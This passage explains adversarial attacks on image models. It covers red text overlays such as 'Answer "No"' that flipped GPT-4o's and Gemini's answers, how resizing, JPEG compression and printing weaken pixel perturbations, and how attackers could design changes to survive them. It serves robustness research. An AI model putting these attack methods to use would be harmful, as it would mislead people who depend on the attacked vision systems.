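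An attacker could exploit this without gradients by trying all eight shifts and keeping any that changes the answer. Writing on the picture works even better. Rosenfeld and colleagues added short red texts such as 'Answer "No"', and at least one of six texts changed GPT-4o's answer on 92% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 41%. Anyone can see the text, but adding it takes much less skill than a pixel attack.

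Both commercial models now have successors, so these rates may not match those of current services. They also don't apply directly to medical scans, which look very different from the test's everyday photographs and may depend on much finer detail.

### What resizing does to a small change

Most models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so a program often shrinks the picture first. The simplest good method averages neighbouring pixels. Halving the width and height this way turns each block of four pixels into one. The table shows one channel of four pixels that all start at 100.

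| Change | Four values | Average | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One pixel raised to the maximum | 255, 100, 100, 100 | 138.75 | 139 |
| One pixel raised by one level | 101, 100, 100, 100 | 100.25 | 100 |
| All four raised by one level | 101, 101, 101, 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Two raised and two lowered by one level | 101, 99, 101, 99 | 100 | 100 |

The bright pixel is still visible, but its change shrinks from 155 levels to 39. Raising a single pixel by one level has no effect in this example, but with other starting values it changes the rounded average about a quarter of the time. Some programs keep the fraction instead of rounding, so the average rises by a quarter of a level.

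The loss is greater for large photographs. Reducing a picture from 3,584 by 3,584 pixels to 224 by 224 averages each block of 256 pixels into one. Turning a single pixel from black to white, the largest change possible, then changes one pixel of the smaller picture by 255/256 of a level, about as much as flipping its lowest bit.

A one-level attack can avoid this loss if the attacker knows how the program will shrink the picture. The attacker computes one-level changes for the small picture, then applies each change to all 256 pixels that are averaged to make that small-picture pixel. Each average changes by exactly one level, and no pixel in the large picture changes by more than one. A few-pixel attack can't do this, because matching the full effect of one pixel in the small picture requires changing all 256 in the large one.

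Other resizing methods give different results. A method that keeps only one pixel from each group of four will either preserve a single changed pixel exactly or remove it.

### JPEG compression

JPEG is designed to discard detail that people rarely notice, which is why *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed using it to remove adversarial changes. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each as a mixture of patterns, from an even shade to fine stripes and checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. In the standard table for brightness at quality 75, the steps range from 5 to 61 and are generally larger for finer patterns.

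Raising one pixel's brightness by one level changes the strength of any pattern by at most 0.25, so rounding usually erases the change. Raising all 64 pixels by one level changes the strength of the even shade by 8, which is exactly one step at this quality, so the change remains after rounding. If the one-level changes alternate up and down like a chessboard, no pattern's strength can change by more than 8, and most of the change is in fine patterns with much larger steps, so rounding normally erases it.

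Raising a single pixel by 155 levels can change each pattern's value by up to 39. Some of that change survives, but rounding spreads it across the block as a faint smudge, so the altered pixel no longer has the colour the attacker chose.

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) measured how compression affects changes spread over the whole picture. The changes were made using the fast gradient sign method, with white-box access to an older network, OverFeat. On average, the network gave its top label for an original photograph a probability of about 0.6. A one-level change reduced that label's probability to below 0.15, and saving the altered picture as a JPEG at quality 75 raised it back to just over 0.4. With changes of 5 or 10 levels, compression hardly helped.

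Any disturbance might undo such a delicate attack, so Dziugaite and colleagues also scattered JPEG's changes at random over the picture. This noise was as strong as the compression but didn't restore the original answers. How JPEG selects what to discard therefore seems to matter, which is consistent with the pattern arithmetic.

Their attacker did not try to make the changes survive compression. *Shield* (2018) tries to make this harder by compressing each block of an image at a randomly chosen quality, and also trains the network on compressed pictures. It notes that JPEG's rounding step gives an attacker no exact gradient. But attackers got past colour-rounding defences by using a smooth approximation of the rounding, and the same method could work on JPEG.

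### Printing and photographing

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran an early test of whether small changes to an image still fool a classifier after the image is photographed. With white-box access to Inception v3, they altered photographs to fool it and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle, cropped the photos, and gave them to the same network.

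The table shows how many of the successful attacks still fooled the network afterwards. The third method repeatedly pushes the picture towards the label the network rated least likely.

| Largest change per channel value | One gradient step | Repeated steps | Towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 39% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 levels | 53% | 48% | 10% |
| 8 levels | 67% | 48% | 14% |
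| 16 levels | 88% | 60% | 28% |

Larger changes generally survived better, and the crude one-step attack survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which a camera destroys more easily. Each experiment started from 102 pictures, and only the successful attacks count towards these rates, so small differences between rates don't mean much.

The survival rates also overstate the effect of two-level changes, because printing and photographing a picture causes some errors anyway. In the one-step experiment, Inception v3 correctly classified 66% of photographed originals and 55% of photographed altered pictures. For attacks towards the least likely label, the gap was three points, 72% against 69%. A one-level change would presumably have even less effect, since camera noise can be that large.

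In separate tests on a computer, changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary repeated attacks at 16 levels. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the repeated attacks. All of these attacks altered the whole picture, so the tests don't show how often changes to a few isolated pixels would survive. A camera photographing a print would tend to blend an isolated pixel with its neighbours, much as resizing does, unless it recorded the print in very fine detail.

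Kurakin and colleagues didn't design their changes to keep working when photographed, and they point out that an attacker who did could succeed more often. They also fooled an image-recognition app on a phone with printed pictures made for a different model, without access to the app's own network. This public demonstration used a few pictures, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work or whether anyone has used one to cause harm.
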